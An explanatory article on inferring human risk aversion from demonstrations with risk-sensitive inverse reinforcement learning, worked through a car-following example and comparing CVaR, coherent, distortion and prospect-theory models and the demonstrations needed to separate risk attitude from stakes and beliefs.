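# Inferring Human Risk Aversion from Demonstrations

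## What inferring risk aversion from behaviour means

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what the person does. An algorithm (the learner) observes a person (the demonstrator) performing a task and searches for the costs that would make the demonstrator's choices sensible. IRL suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can specify. Driving is the usual example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng pointed out that it may be difficult to write down exactly how a driver should trade off competing aims.

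Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator ranks uncertain prospects by average cost alone, but people often do not. Someone who insures a house expects to pay more in premiums than they will get back in claims, but buys the policy because a fire would be so much worse than the premium. Risk-sensitive IRL drops this assumption and estimates both the costs and how the demonstrator weighs variance and rare, very bad outcomes.

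### From costs to behaviour, and back

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices under uncertainty. It has four parts. The states describe the situations that can arise, such as a car's position and speed. The actions are what the decision-maker can do in each state. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. The costs measure how bad each step is. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

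A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or a probability for each action. Because chance intervenes, the same policy can lead to a cheap trip on one day and an expensive one on the next, so comparing policies requires some way of boiling the possible totals down to one number. The common choice is the expected cost:

J(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T) ]

Here π is the policy, c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and E averages over all the ways in which chance could play out. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call this objective risk-neutral. They note that worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria exist too, but that expected cost is the most common in the literature. (Much of that literature speaks of rewards to maximise. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed.)

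IRL infers costs from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, whereas planning takes the costs as known and looks for the best policy. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the advantage of IRL with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing some example routes. A robot that copies the demonstrator's turns has no basis for choosing one at an intersection the demonstrator never visited. If the robot has inferred that the demonstrator prefers high speed limits and few stop signs, it can choose a sensible route through streets that aren't in any demonstration.

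Costs are hard to infer because many cost functions fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a cost function that assigns zero to everything makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. IRL algorithms differ largely in how they choose among the candidates, and all of them need some assumption about how costs lead to choices.

Perfect optimisation is too strict an assumption. If the demonstrator always took the best action, a single slip would have probability zero, and one odd turn in a thousand could rule out the correct costs. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann choice model, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

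P(a | s) = exp(−Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(−Q(s, b)/σ)

Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a now and acting well afterwards, the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b, and σ sets the amount of noise. As σ shrinks toward zero, the demonstrator always takes the action with the lowest expected cost. As σ grows, the choice approaches uniformly random. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the formula's first use in IRL to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which computed a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. Bayesian IRL attributes the randomness to the demonstrator's mistakes. Economists had long used the same formula, but in their models the demonstrator makes no mistakes, and the randomness represents considerations that the observer cannot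 see.

### A driver who keeps a wide gap

Suppose a driver behind another car can either follow closely or keep a wide gap. Following closely has a 1% chance of a crash, which has a cost of 100, and otherwise has a cost of 0. Keeping a wide gap always has a cost of 2, in lost time. The expected cost of following closely is 0.01 × 100 = 1, half the cost of keeping a wide gap, so a risk-neutral driver follows closely.

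Many people still keep the gap. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, used a driving-simulator task with a similar trade-off. Ten participants had to follow an erratic lead car as closely as they could without hitting it, and their driving styles ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral.

A risk-neutral learner that observes the wide gap and knows the 1% figure can explain the gap only through the costs. Let C be the cost of a crash and G the cost of the gap. Keeping the gap minimises expected cost only if 0.01 × C is at least G, which means a crash must be at least 100 times as bad as the gap. It is actually 50 times as bad. The learner must therefore conclude that a crash costs at least 200, that the gap costs at most 1, or some mixture of the two.

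Allowing for errors does not help much. With the true costs and σ = 1, the Boltzmann model gives keeping the gap a probability of about 27%. More noise raises that probability toward 50% but never past it, because the option with the lower expected cost is always more probable under the model. The model therefore cannot fit a driver who keeps the gap nine times out of ten if it uses the true costs. To fit that driver with G = 2, the learner has to raise the cost of a crash to about 420 if σ = 1, or about 222 if σ = 0.1. The inferred cost of a crash thus depends on how error-prone the learner assumes the driver to be.

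The inflated cost matters because it leads to the wrong behaviour in some situations. Suppose the learner has inferred a cost of 300 for a crash, and the brakes begin to fail. Staying on the road carries a 50% chance of the same crash, while steering into a ditch has a certain cost of 120. The learner computes an expected cost of 0.5 × 300 = 150 for staying on the road, so it predicts that the driver will choose the ditch. But the driver assigns a crash a cost of 100, so staying on the road can never cost more than 100, and no amount of risk aversion would make a certain 120 the better choice. The learner has mistaken a dislike of uncertainty for a dislike of crashes, and a car that acted on its estimate would steer into the ditch when the driver would rather stay on the road.

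### Stakes, beliefs and risk attitude

At least three different things can lie behind the wide gap. Stakes are how bad each outcome is for the demonstrator when it is certain to happen. Beliefs are the probabilities that the demonstrator assigns to the outcomes, which may differ from the true ones. Risk attitude is how the demonstrator ranks uncertain prospects once the stakes and the probabilities are settled. Here are three drivers who all judge that following closely costs 3, and who all prefer to pay 2 for the gap:

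| What explains the gap | Cost of a certain crash | Believed chance of a crash | Weight per unit of probability on the crash | Judged cost of following closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | 300 | 1% | 1 | 3 |
| Beliefs | 100 | 3% | 1 | 3 |
| Risk attitude | 100 | 1% | 3 | 3 |

The driver with high stakes may have a child in the back seat. The driver with mistaken beliefs may have just read about a pile-up. The risk-averse driver has the same stakes and beliefs as a risk-neutral driver, but gives the bad outcome more weight than its probability. A coherent risk measure can express this reweighting because it takes the worst expected cost over a set of probability distributions. A learner that observes only the gap cannot tell the three drivers apart.

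The riskiness of a scene is easily confused with a person's risk aversion, because the word "risk" is used for both. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) infers how risky each part of a scene is from the regions people avoid and the small detours they make, and produces a map of the danger to help a robot plan. But a person may take a detour around a hot stove because a burn would be terrible, because they overestimate the chance of touching it, or because they are cautious by temperament. The map records the detour in all three cases without distinguishing between them.

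Researchers often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. The analyst can then estimate the probabilities from data and treat the beliefs as known. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Another approach is to fix the reward and infer the beliefs. They cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, which takes the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and infers what servers believe about how the direction of a serve changes their chances. Both approaches assume that the demonstrator cares about expected reward. If the demonstrator's risk attitude is also unknown, fixing only the beliefs or only the reward still leaves two unknowns.

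Beliefs raise a further problem, because people do not always act as if they had a definite probability in mind. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls; another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. When drawing a red ball pays $10, most people prefer the urn with the known mix. When black pays instead, they still prefer the known mix. The first choice suggests they think the other urn has fewer than 50 red balls, and the second suggests they think it has fewer than 50 black ones, which cannot both be true. This pattern is called ambiguity aversion, a dislike of prospects whose probabilities are unknown.

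This matters for driving because drivers aren't told that the probability is 1%. Singh and colleagues therefore assume that their demonstrators know what might happen on the road but not how likely it is. Their model can then represent a driver who dislikes risk and a driver who is unsure of the odds in the same way, as a set of probability distributions. This is convenient for estimation, but it means that the estimate alone can't distinguish between the two.

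### Predicting people and acting for them

How much the distinction matters depends on what the estimate is for. One use is to predict behaviour, such as whether the driver in the lane next to a self-driving car will brake. Rawat and Rust report that the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The other use is to act for people or advise them. Rawat and Rust give the example of Google Maps, where researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used the result to recommend routes, with a reported 16–24% improvement in route quality.

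A learner that confuses stakes, beliefs and risk attitude can still predict behaviour well, as long as the new situations resemble the old ones. A driver who keeps a large gap to the car ahead because they overestimate the chance of a crash will do the same tomorrow, so a good prediction has to include the effect of that error.

When a car drives for its owner, how closely it should follow other cars depends on why the owner keeps a large gap. If the owner overestimates the risk of an accident and the car has better statistics, it arguably should not inherit the mistake and should follow more closely. If the owner has high stakes, it should keep the gap. If the owner is risk-averse, the right choice is contested. One view is that a preference for certainty is the owner's business, just like a preference for scenery, and the car should respect it. Another is that over thousands of trips the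 owner will actually live with the average loss, so the car would serve the owner better by minimising it. Demonstrations cannot settle that disagreement, though they can show how much the car's behaviour depends on it.

The problem is hardest for catastrophes, where it is unclear whether a machine can learn from people how cautious to be or whether the designer has to set the level of caution. Learning is appealing because people differ, and a designer has no special knowledge of how much safety each of them wants. But the choices a learner observes mostly involve modest risks. Suppose a driver faces a one-in-a-million chance of a loss 10,000 times as bad as the crash. This has an expected loss of 1, the same as following closely. A driver who gives up 2 to avoid the risk of an ordinary crash might give up 2, 50 or nothing to avoid this one, and we can't tell which from the gap. The designer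 therefore has to choose an assumption for extrapolating from the ordinary risk to the catastrophic one.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem and characterised all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and Ziebart and colleagues (2008) made the approach practical and tolerant of imperfect demonstrations, but still judged behaviour by expected reward. Attempts to measure risk attitudes from choices came mostly from neuroeconomics, which studies decisions together with brain activity. Singh and colleagues cite brain-imaging experiments from 2005 and 2014 and regard their models of risk as quite limited. In July 2017, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues published the first version of inverse reinforcement learning to use coherent risk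 measures, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*. They proposed inferring a demonstrator's risk measure and cost function together, and tried the method on ten people in a simulated driving game. Singh and colleagues then extended it to demonstrators who plan for a sequence of uncertain events, partly because earlier methods had required the analyst to choose the risk measure in advance, which is hard when the person's attitude to risk is what the analyst wants to learn.

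## Choosing a model of the demonstrator's risk attitude

A learner can infer only the risk attitudes its model can represent. The main candidates each modify the average cost. Expected utility transforms the costs before averaging them, distortion measures transform the probabilities, and cumulative prospect theory transforms both. Mean-variance adds a penalty for variance. Coherent risk measures compute the average cost under several probability distributions and take the highest.

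Each model turns an uncertain cost Z into a single number, ρ(Z), and predicts that the demonstrator will choose the option with the lowest number. In the car-following example, following closely has an average cost of 1 (a 1% chance of a crash that costs 100), while keeping a gap has a certain cost of 2. To predict that the demonstrator will keep the gap, a model has to assign a higher number to following closely.

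### Expected utility

In expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, a person chooses the option with the lowest average E[u(Z)], where Z is the option's uncertain cost and u(Z) measures how bad that cost is for the person. If u curves upward, each extra unit of cost is worse for the person than the one before, and the person is risk-averse.

One common curve is the power function u(z) = z^k. Following closely then scores 0.01 × 100^k and keeping the gap scores 2^k, so the driver keeps the gap if 50^k is greater than 100. This is true for any k above about 1.18, so the curve only needs to bend slightly.

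Another is the exponential, u(z) = e^(βz). Converting the average back into units of cost gives the entropic risk measure:

ρ(Z) = (1/β) ln E[e^(βZ)]

This is the certain cost that the person finds as bad as the gamble. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives its limits as the ordinary average when β approaches zero and the worst possible outcome when β grows without bound. The driver keeps the gap if β is above about 0.013.

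Both curves can explain the gap, but they disagree about nearly everything else. Here is the most that two drivers would pay to get rid of a risk:

| Risk | Exponential, β = 0.02 | Power, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1% chance of losing 100 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 1% chance of losing 1,000 | 770 | 22 |
| 1% chance of losing 100, on top of a certain loss of 50 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

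The exponential driver is close to risk-neutral about the smallest loss but would accept a sure loss of 77 times the average to avoid the largest. Singh and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, Rabin's calibration theorem. The power driver's caution grows only in proportion to the stakes, but it also depends on how much the driver has already lost on the trip. After a sure loss of 50, this driver would no longer give up 2 for the gap.

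Expected utility has a further drawback in IRL, where the costs are usually unknown as well. In this one choice, the driver with k = 1.2 behaves exactly like a risk-neutral driver whose costs equal the values of u, 251 for a crash and 2.3 for the gap. The learner can separate the curve from the costs only if the costs are known some other way, for example because they are amounts of money. The same ambiguity arises when designers make a robot cautious by reshaping its cost function. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, warn that this can turn into "cost function hacking".

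The theory also weights each outcome by its stated probability. Singh and colleagues argue that this makes it a poor description of people. Experiments going back to Maurice Allais in 1953 have found choices under risk that don't fit the theory, and it can't represent a difference between known and unknown odds.

### Mean-variance

The mean-variance criterion adds a penalty for spread:

ρ(Z) = E[Z] + b × Var[Z]

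Following closely has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, so the driver keeps the gap if b is above about 0.0101. The formula is popular in robotics and easy to estimate, since it needs only two statistics and one parameter.

However, variance counts good surprises as heavily as bad ones. A lottery ticket that costs 2 and has a 1% chance of paying out 100 has an average cost of 1 and a variance of 99, the same as the 1% chance of a crash. A mean-variance model therefore has to treat the two as equally bad, and a learner that uses it cannot discover that a driver fears crashes but enjoys lotteries.

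The mean-variance criterion can prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse. Majumdar and Pavone compare two robot controllers in four equally likely situations, one with costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. With a variance weight of b = 1, the better controller scores 3.75 and the worse one 3.4375 (lower is preferred), because raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces the variance by more than it raises the mean. If costs follow a bell curve, mean-variance coincides with the entropic risk measure with β = 2b and such reversals disappear, but the costs of crashes don't follow a bell curve.

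### Coherent risk measures

Instead of starting from a formula, Philippe Artzner and colleagues asked in 1999 which rules a sensible measure of financial risk should obey. A risk measure is coherent if it obeys these four, for any uncertain costs Z and Z′:

- Monotonicity: if Z is no greater than Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a for any certain cost a.
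- Positive homogeneity: ρ(tZ) = tρ(Z) for any t ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

Majumdar and Pavone explain the rules with an imaginary agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's risks. If one robot's costs are at least as high as another's in every outcome, its deposit should be at least as large. Adding a guaranteed cost of 10 raises the deposit by 10, and doubling every cost doubles the deposit. Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.

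A representation theorem shows what all coherent measures have in common. When there are finitely many outcomes, a measure is coherent exactly when it can be written as

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z]

where P is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, the risk envelope. The person acts as if an opponent could pick any distribution in the envelope and always picked the one with the highest average cost.

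With two outcomes, crash or no crash, the envelope is a range of crash probabilities. If it contains only the true figure of 1%, the driver is risk-neutral. If it runs from 0% to 100%, the whole simplex of possible distributions, the driver considers only the worst case and values following closely at 100. A driver whose envelope runs from 0.5% to 3% values following closely at 3 and keeps the gap. Any coherent driver keeps the gap if the top of the range is above 2%. The bottom of the range doesn't affect this choice, so we can't infer it from seeing the driver keep the gap.

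The best-known coherent measure is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. For continuous costs it is the average of everything beyond a cutoff. A formula that also covers discrete costs is

CVaR_α(Z) = min over r of { r + E[max(Z − r, 0)] / α }

The worst 10% of close-following trips consists of the 1% that crash and another 9% that cost nothing, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10. In general it is 1/α for any α of at least 1%, and the driver keeps the gap if α is below 0.5. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary mean. CVaR's envelope contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. (Papers differ on the labelling. What is called α = 0.05 here appears elsewhere as the 95% level.)

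An older measure, value-at-risk, gives only the cutoff, not how bad outcomes get beyond it. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with three outcomes, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One option has costs of 1, 2 and 3, and the other has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion. The second option has the lower value-at-risk at the 30% level, 1.99 compared with 2. Value-at-risk also isn't subadditive. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value-at-risk with CVaR in its guidelines for assessing market risk.

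The envelope also explains the Ellsberg urns. If failing to win the $10 counts as a cost of 10, a bet on either colour from the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls has an expected cost of 5, because that urn's envelope contains a single distribution. If the person thinks the other urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70% red, the worst case for a bet on red is 30% red, which gives a 70% chance of losing and an expected cost of 7. The worst case for a bet on black is 70% red, which also gives 7. The person can therefore consistently prefer the known urn for both bets, because the worst-case distribution may change with the bet.

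Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Singh and colleagues cite a 2010 comparison by John Hey and colleagues, in which a related worst-case model of ambiguity aversion outperformed several other models on one-off decisions.

### Do the axioms fit people?

Majumdar and Pavone propose their axioms as standards for how a robot should assess risk. A demonstrator may not satisfy them, and a learner that allows only coherent risk measures will then infer the wrong risk attitude.

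Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful axiom. Suppose a driver keeps a gap to the car ahead when a crash is a loss of 100 and keeping the gap is a loss of 2. The axiom requires the same choice when both losses are divided by 100 or multiplied by 10,000. Yet it seems ordinary for someone to risk a small parking fine and still pay well over the average loss to insure a house.

Under the axiom, a driver's caution stays the same when the losses themselves become a hundred times larger. Majumdar and Pavone defend this as a mere change of units, but it is a stronger claim. An exponential driver's choices also stay the same when costs are converted from dollars to cents, provided that β is converted too.

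The entropic risk measure breaks this axiom, and rewriting it shows how:

ρ(Z) = max over q of { E_q[Z] − D(q, p)/β }

Here p is the true distribution and D(q, p) is the relative entropy, a measure of how far q differs from p. The opponent may now pick any q but is penalized for moving away from p. The penalty for a given q doesn't grow with the size of the losses, so the opponent moves further from p when losses are larger. For the driver with β = 0.02, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of 1.2% when the loss is 10, 6.9% when it is 100, and nearly 100% when it is 1,000. A coherent measure would use the same weight for all three.

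Translation invariance is doubtful for people whose caution depends on what they have already lost, like the power driver above. Subadditivity assumes that risks can offset each other. Majumdar and Pavone themselves question this assumption for low-level control. For example, if a humanoid robot must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, the risks may not offset each other because the robot cannot do one task without the other.

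These axioms are also convenient, which partly explains their appeal. Singh and colleagues model the demonstrator's cost as a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the car ahead. Under translation invariance and positive homogeneity, shifting all costs equally or scaling them by a positive factor doesn't change the demonstrator's choices, so the weights can be set to sum to one. Under an exponential curve, the scale would affect choices, so the learner would have to estimate it too.

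### Distortion and spectral measures

A distortion measure leaves the costs alone and reweights their probabilities. For costs that are never negative, the formula is

ρ(Z) = ∫₀^∞ h(P(Z > x)) dx

The distortion function h takes the chance that the cost exceeds x and returns the weight that the person gives to that chance. If h(t) = t, the person evaluates costs by their ordinary mean. The driver evaluates following closely as a cost of 100 × h(0.01), so they keep the gap if they give the 1% chance a weight above 2%. CVaR is the special case h(t) = min(t/α, 1).

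If h rises from 0 to 1 and bends downward throughout, the measure is coherent. It then has an equivalent form that ranks the outcomes from best to worst and gives the worse ones at least as much weight:

ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ σ(u) F⁻¹(u) du

F⁻¹(u) is the cost at position u in the ranking, and σ is a weighting curve that never falls and averages 1. Measures of this form are called spectral. Majumdar and Pavone reach the same class by adding two axioms to the original four. Law invariance means that prospects with the same distribution of costs have the same value. Comonotone additivity means that combining costs that rise and fall together gives no diversification benefit.

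Every measure in this class is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, so it can describe people whom no single α fits. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) gives the mixture of the plain average with one CVaR as a useful case. A driver who puts 90% of the weight on the average and 10% on the worst 1% of outcomes values following closely at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. A driver who uses CVaR at α = 0.092 gives it the same value, so data on crashes alone would not distinguish the two. They would differ when faced with a 20% chance of losing 10. The mixed driver would accept a certain loss of at most 2.8 to avoid it, while the CVaR driver would accept the full 10.

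Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the restrictions on the shape of h and let it fall as well as rise. Their class includes value-at-risk and measures of pure spread. A measure of pure spread might suit a commuter who mainly wants trips of predictable length. They argue that real preferences often fall outside the coherent class, but they offer this as motivation and do not test it on people. However, a measure with a falling h can rank a worse option above a better one, as mean-variance can.

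Distortion measures cannot explain why people prefer the known urn in Ellsberg's experiment whichever colour they bet on. Applying one requires a single probability for red in the unknown urn. If that probability is 50%, the person should be indifferent between the urns, because distortion measures are law-invariant. Otherwise, the person should prefer the unknown urn for one of the two colours.

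### Cumulative prospect theory

Cumulative prospect theory is the most explicitly psychological of these models. It measures every outcome against a reference point, often the status quo, and treats losses and gains differently. A gain of x counts as x^a, and a loss of x counts as −λx^a, where a value of λ above 1 makes losses loom larger than gains. The theory also weights probabilities, commonly with the curve

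w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With several outcomes, cumulative prospect theory applies its probability weighting function to cumulative probabilities, as a distortion measure does, but separately for gains and losses. Gagne and Dayan (2021) point out in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* that the weighting function alone can count as a distortion measure, and that the full theory adds the reference point and loss aversion.

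Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who published the theory in 1992, estimated a at about 0.88, λ at about 2.25, and γ at about 0.69 for losses. With these figures, a 1% chance of a crash gets a weight of about 4%. Both options are losses, so λ multiplies both and drops out of the comparison. Following closely then has a weighted loss of 0.04 × 100^0.88, or about 2.3, against 2^0.88, or about 1.8, for keeping the gap, so the driver keeps the gap. The driver does so only because the small chance of a crash is overweighted. The exponent below 1 pushes the driver toward following closely, because it makes large losses feel less than proportionally bad. It raises the weight the crash must exceed for the driver to keep the gap from 2% to about 3.2%.

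The same curve gives likely losses less weight than their probability. A person with these parameters would pay only about 75 to escape a 90% chance of losing 100, although the average loss is 90. This person is cautious about rare losses but gambles on likely ones. A coherent measure whose envelope contains the true distribution cannot reproduce this behavior, because it would value the risk at 90 or more.

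The reference point is hard for the learner to identify because demonstrations rarely show what the driver was expecting. If the driver has already accepted arriving late, keeping the gap doesn't feel like a loss, while following closely offers a small gain and a 1% chance of a large loss. Loss aversion then makes keeping the gap more attractive, even though the road and the odds are the same.

Gagne and Dayan describe prospect theory as well validated for single decisions but largely unexplored for sequences of decisions. The theory suits a learner that has to predict what people will do, including their mistakes. A system that acts for someone has less reason to use it, because that person might not want the system to gamble when losses are likely.

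### Sequences of decisions

Driving involves a long series of choices, and there are two main ways to extend a risk measure to a series. The total-cost approach, also called static, applies the measure once to everything the trip will cost: ρ(Z₀ + Z₁ + … + Z_T). The nested approach applies it step by step, working back from the end:

Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + … + ρ_{T−1}(Z_T) … ))

For a risk-neutral person the two agree. For most others they do not.

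Suppose a driver uses CVaR at α = 0.4, the average cost of the worst 40% of trips, to make a plan before setting off. There is an even chance of meeting no other car, in which case the trip costs nothing. Keeping a wide gap behind any car costs 2 on half of all trips, so its CVaR is 2. Following closely has a 0.5% chance of a crash, which costs 100, so its CVaR is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and the driver plans to follow closely. But once a car appears, the chance of a crash is 1%, the CVaR of following closely is 2.5, and the driver prefers the gap.

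This is a failure of time consistency, the requirement that an option which will look no riskier in any situation at the next step must not look riskier now. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes such reversals as a drawback of the total-cost approach, which it says is prevalent among practitioners. Gagne and Dayan compare three ways in which a person who uses CVaR might respond:

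- A fixed-α driver reassesses the rest of the trip with α = 0.4 each time, and so abandons the plan when a car appears.
- A precommitted driver sticks to the original assessment. The worst 40% of all trips can make up 80% of the trips that meet a car, so this driver switches to α = 0.8, values following closely at 1.25, and carries out the plan.
- A nested driver builds the later assessment into the plan, and intends to keep the gap from the start.

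Nesting can make people look extremely cautious. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples (converted here to costs), an agent can accept a certain loss of 4 or take a path that leads to a loss of 5 only if four separate events, each with a 10% chance, all occur, which has a probability of one in 10,000. At α = 0.1, nested CVaR counts only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, so it assigns the path a loss of 5 and the agent accepts the loss of 4.

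They also simulated a grid in which an agent gains 3 for reaching a goal, loses 2 for quitting, and loses 15 for falling into a lava pit. At each step, the agent may slip toward the lava. At α = 0.18, the nested agent quits at once. The fixed-α agent sets out for the goal but turns back if it slips. The precommitted agent keeps going even on the row beside the lava, although it would quit if it had started there.

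A learner that watched the precommitted agent only beside the lava would conclude that it was reckless. An estimated α has no meaning until the analyst specifies how it applies over time, because the same value produces three different behaviours. People may well respond to their past luck. Gagne and Dayan cite a finding that people take more risk after a loss only if the loss is not yet final. A nested measure with the same ρ at every step cannot represent this effect. Gagne and Dayan's own data do not show which version of CVaR best describes people, since all three gave equivalent results for the 792 participants in a simpler two-step task.

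The choice also affects what the learner has to record. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that the best policy for a total-cost measure can depend on history as well as the present state. The usual remedy, according to *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), is to add the running total of past rewards or costs to the state. The exponential curve does not need this total, because e^(β(past + future)) equals e^(β × past) times e^(β × future), so past costs multiply every option's score by the same amount and cancel out. With discounting, however, the calculation needs a different risk parameter at each step.

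With a nested measure the present state is enough. Cheng and colleagues use a discounted version for a demonstrator who faces the same kind of choice indefinitely:

V(s) = C(s) + d × min over a of ρ(V(s′))

V(s) is the risk-adjusted cost of being in state s, C(s) is the immediate cost, d is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and s′ is the random next state after action a. No policy that uses the history can do better than the best policy that depends only on the current state. Singh and colleagues also use nested measures for their multi-step model of drivers.

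The drawback of nested measures is that they are hard to interpret. A CVaR of a CVaR of a CVaR is harder to explain to a car's owner than a statement about the worst 5% of trips. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested measures but leave open whether the trade-off is avoidable.

Observing a single policy may not show which kind of risk measure the demonstrator uses. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs a nested measure that makes the policy time consistent, under a technical assumption. This measure may differ from state to state. Requiring the same measure in every state, as Singh and colleagues do, is an assumption that further demonstrations could contradict.

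### Matching the model to the data and the purpose

| Model | Driver keeps the wide gap if | Data it suits | Purpose it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a power curve | k is above 1.18 | Known costs, such as money, and known odds | Measuring how caution depends on what a person has already lost |
| Entropic risk | β is above 0.013 | Long sequences with a moderate range of stakes | Planning for total cost without tracking past costs |
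| Mean-variance | b is above 0.0101 | Costs spread evenly around their average | Modelling everyday variation, such as travel times |
| General coherent measure | The envelope includes a crash probability above 2% | A few known outcomes with odds the demonstrator may not know | Imitating people who dislike both risk and ambiguity |
| CVaR | α is below 0.5 | Few demonstrations, known odds | Summarising concern about bad outcomes in one number |
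| Distortion or spectral measure | The 1% chance gets a weight above 2% | Many choices across a wide range of known odds | Learning how concern varies between common and rare losses |
| Cumulative prospect theory | The 1% chance gets a weight above 3.2% (with a = 0.88) | Single choices with a clear reference point | Predicting what people will do, mistakes included |

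## Choosing demonstrations that separate risk attitude from stakes and beliefs

A driver who keeps a wide gap may have high stakes, mistaken beliefs or an aversion to risk, and a learner cannot tell which from one choice. More choices of the same kind may not help. If the driver uses CVaR, all three explanations predict the same decision in every choice between a rare hazard and a certain loss. A learner that observes thousands of these choices can measure how cautious the driver is but cannot determine which explanation is correct.

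### Why rare hazards reveal so little

Suppose a loss of C has probability p, and the cost is otherwise 0. If p is no greater than α, the worst share α of outcomes includes every case in which the loss happens, plus some in which it doesn't. The loss makes up a fraction p/α of that worst share, so

CVaR_α(Z) = pC/α

A risk-neutral driver who values the loss at C/α has an expected cost of p × (C/α), which is the same number. So does a risk-neutral driver who values the loss at C but believes its probability is p/α. This holds for every p up to α, so all three drivers accept and refuse the same sure costs.

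With α = 0.4 and a crash cost of 100, the CVaR driver assigns a 1% chance of a crash a cost of 0.01 × 100/0.4 = 2.5. A risk-neutral driver with a crash cost of 250 assigns it the same cost, as does a risk-neutral driver with a crash cost of 100 who believes the chance is 2.5%. All three would accept a cost of 2 to keep the gap, but not a cost of 3.

The same argument applies to prospects with several possible losses. If the total probability of any loss is at most α, CVaR equals the expected cost divided by α, whatever the sizes of the losses. The factor 1/α cancels when the driver compares two such hazards. For example, a 6% chance of losing 50 has an expected cost of 3, and a 2.5% chance of losing 100 has an expected cost of 2.5. A risk-neutral driver picks the 2.5% chance, and so does every CVaR driver with α of 0.06 or more. An observer therefore learns almost nothing about α from this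 choice.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann which suggests that even a flexible algorithm cannot separate the explanations by itself. If an algorithm learns the reward and the model of the demonstrator together from a single stream of behaviour, and favours explanations that are simple overall, some degenerate solutions will always fit. The extra information needed to separate the explanations has to come from assumptions or from better-chosen demonstrations.

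### Certain outcomes and known odds

Two more choices are enough to separate the three drivers. In one, the driver chooses between a guaranteed crash and a sure cost of 150. The other repeats the original choice, but with a display that shows the true chance of a crash, which we assume the driver trusts.

| Choice | High stakes (crash costs 250) | Mistaken belief (2.5% chance) | Risk aversion (CVaR, α = 0.4) |
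|---|---|---|---|
| Follow closely, or pay 2 | Pays 2 | Pays 2 | Pays 2 |
| A sure crash, or pay 150 | Pays 150 | Accepts the crash | Accepts the crash |
| Follow closely with a stated 1% chance of a crash, or pay 2 | Pays 2 | Follows closely | Pays 2 |

When the crash is certain, only the driver with high stakes can be identified, because beliefs and risk attitude have no effect. The other two drivers both value the crash at 100, so they choose alike. Telling them the probability of a crash separates them, because it corrects the mistaken belief but leaves the risk-averse driver as cautious as before.

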